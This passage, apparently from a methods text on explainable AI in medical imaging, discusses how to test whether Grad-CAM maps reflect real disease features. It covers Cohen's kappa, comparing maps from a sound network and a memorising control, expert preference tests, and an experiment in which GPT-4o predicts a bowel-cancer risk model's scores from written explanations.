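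Cohen's kappa, a common measure for categories, corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

If two experts each call 95 of 100 maps good and agree on 92, then $p_e$ is 0.905 and $\kappa$ is only 0.16. In *Addressing Clinical Ambiguity in Breast Density Assessment*, two radiologists, one of them a co-author, assessed 100 randomly chosen Grad-CAM maps with a kappa of 0.82. This high agreement shows only that the two radiologists judged the maps alike, and they might have agreed just as well about maps from a memorising network. When comparing models, it is more useful to measure whether experts agree on which of the two maps is better.

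### Reading the two tests together

The same maps should also be compared numerically, as described earlier. In the table, "differ" means maps from the sound and memorising networks are less alike than maps from two sound networks with different starting weights.

| | Experts prefer the sound model's maps | Experts show no preference |
|---|---|---|
| **Maps differ numerically** | The maps depend on the true labels, and experts can see the difference. A high rating is some evidence that a network has learned signs of the disease. | The maps depend on the labels, but experts can't use the difference. A high rating is no evidence that a network has learned the disease. |
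| **Maps do not differ numerically** | The measure may miss a small but visible change, such as a bright spot moving from a drain to the lung. Otherwise, the cause may be chance or failed blinding. | The maps give no evidence of learning on these images. The method may ignore the labels, or the images may offer only one thing to mark. |

Even a result in the top left cell doesn't show that the method is faithful. The method could mark the right place for the sound model for reasons unrelated to its computation, so the experimenter still has to cover the marked areas and check whether the model's score falls.

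Concluding "no preference" also requires enough data. An interval from −0.02 to 0.62 includes zero, but it also includes differences large enough to matter, so the invented study could not support either cell in the right-hand column. To support one of them, the whole interval would have to lie inside a range the experimenter declared negligible in advance.

Experts could also prefer the memorising model's maps. If the maps were successfully matched for colour and smoothness, that result would be a reason not to choose between classifiers by how plausible their maps look.

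### Valid features that experts do not recognise

Experts can grade a map only against what they already know. If a sound network has found a real sign of disease that medicine has not described, graders would mark its map down, even though Schirris and colleagues mention new biological insight as one possible benefit of explaining such models. The scoring rules can make this worse. In the retinal study by Maliagkani and colleagues, the first screening marked down maps that extended outside the layers of the retina.

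This objection matters when experts don't prefer the sound model's maps. The model may still be using real features that are unfamiliar to them, so the experimenter needs a test that doesn't rely on medical opinion. If experts do prefer the sound model's maps, unfamiliar features can't explain the preference.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments with one such test, in which participants studied five examples and then predicted a classifier's output on seven new images. One task used leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape, so participants had to learn from the explanations which veins or edges mattered. Their predictions were worse with uninformative explanations than with none.

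To use this test with a memorising control, the experimenter should change only the maps that experts study, and always ask them afterwards to predict the sound model's answers. Predicting the memorising network's answers on new patients would be pointless, because those answers follow no medical rule. If the sound model's maps help experts more than the memorising network's maps do, they carry information about the sound model, however odd they look.

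Researchers can also put a suspected sign into words and test it. Schirris and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, a description of each patch of bowel cancer tissue and a written explanation of how a risk model works. They then asked GPT-4o to predict whether the risk model had scored the patch high or low. They used two deliberately bad explanations as controls.

| Explanation | AUC, all 132 patches | AUC, the 29 with the most extreme scores |
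|---|---|---|
| Camels raise the score and cows lower it | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Immune cells raise the score and tumour cells lower it | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Tumour cells raise the score and immune cells lower it | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| A detailed account from earlier analyses | 0.62 | 0.79 |

The irrelevant explanation did little better than guessing, and the reversed one did much worse, as expected. The detailed account was barely better than the single sentence about tumour and immune cells.

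A statement that passes this test describes what the classifier responds to, which could still be a shortcut. To find out whether an unfamiliar sign belongs to the disease, researchers would have to check whether it still accompanies the diagnosis in patients from other hospitals, where scanners, staining and markers are different.
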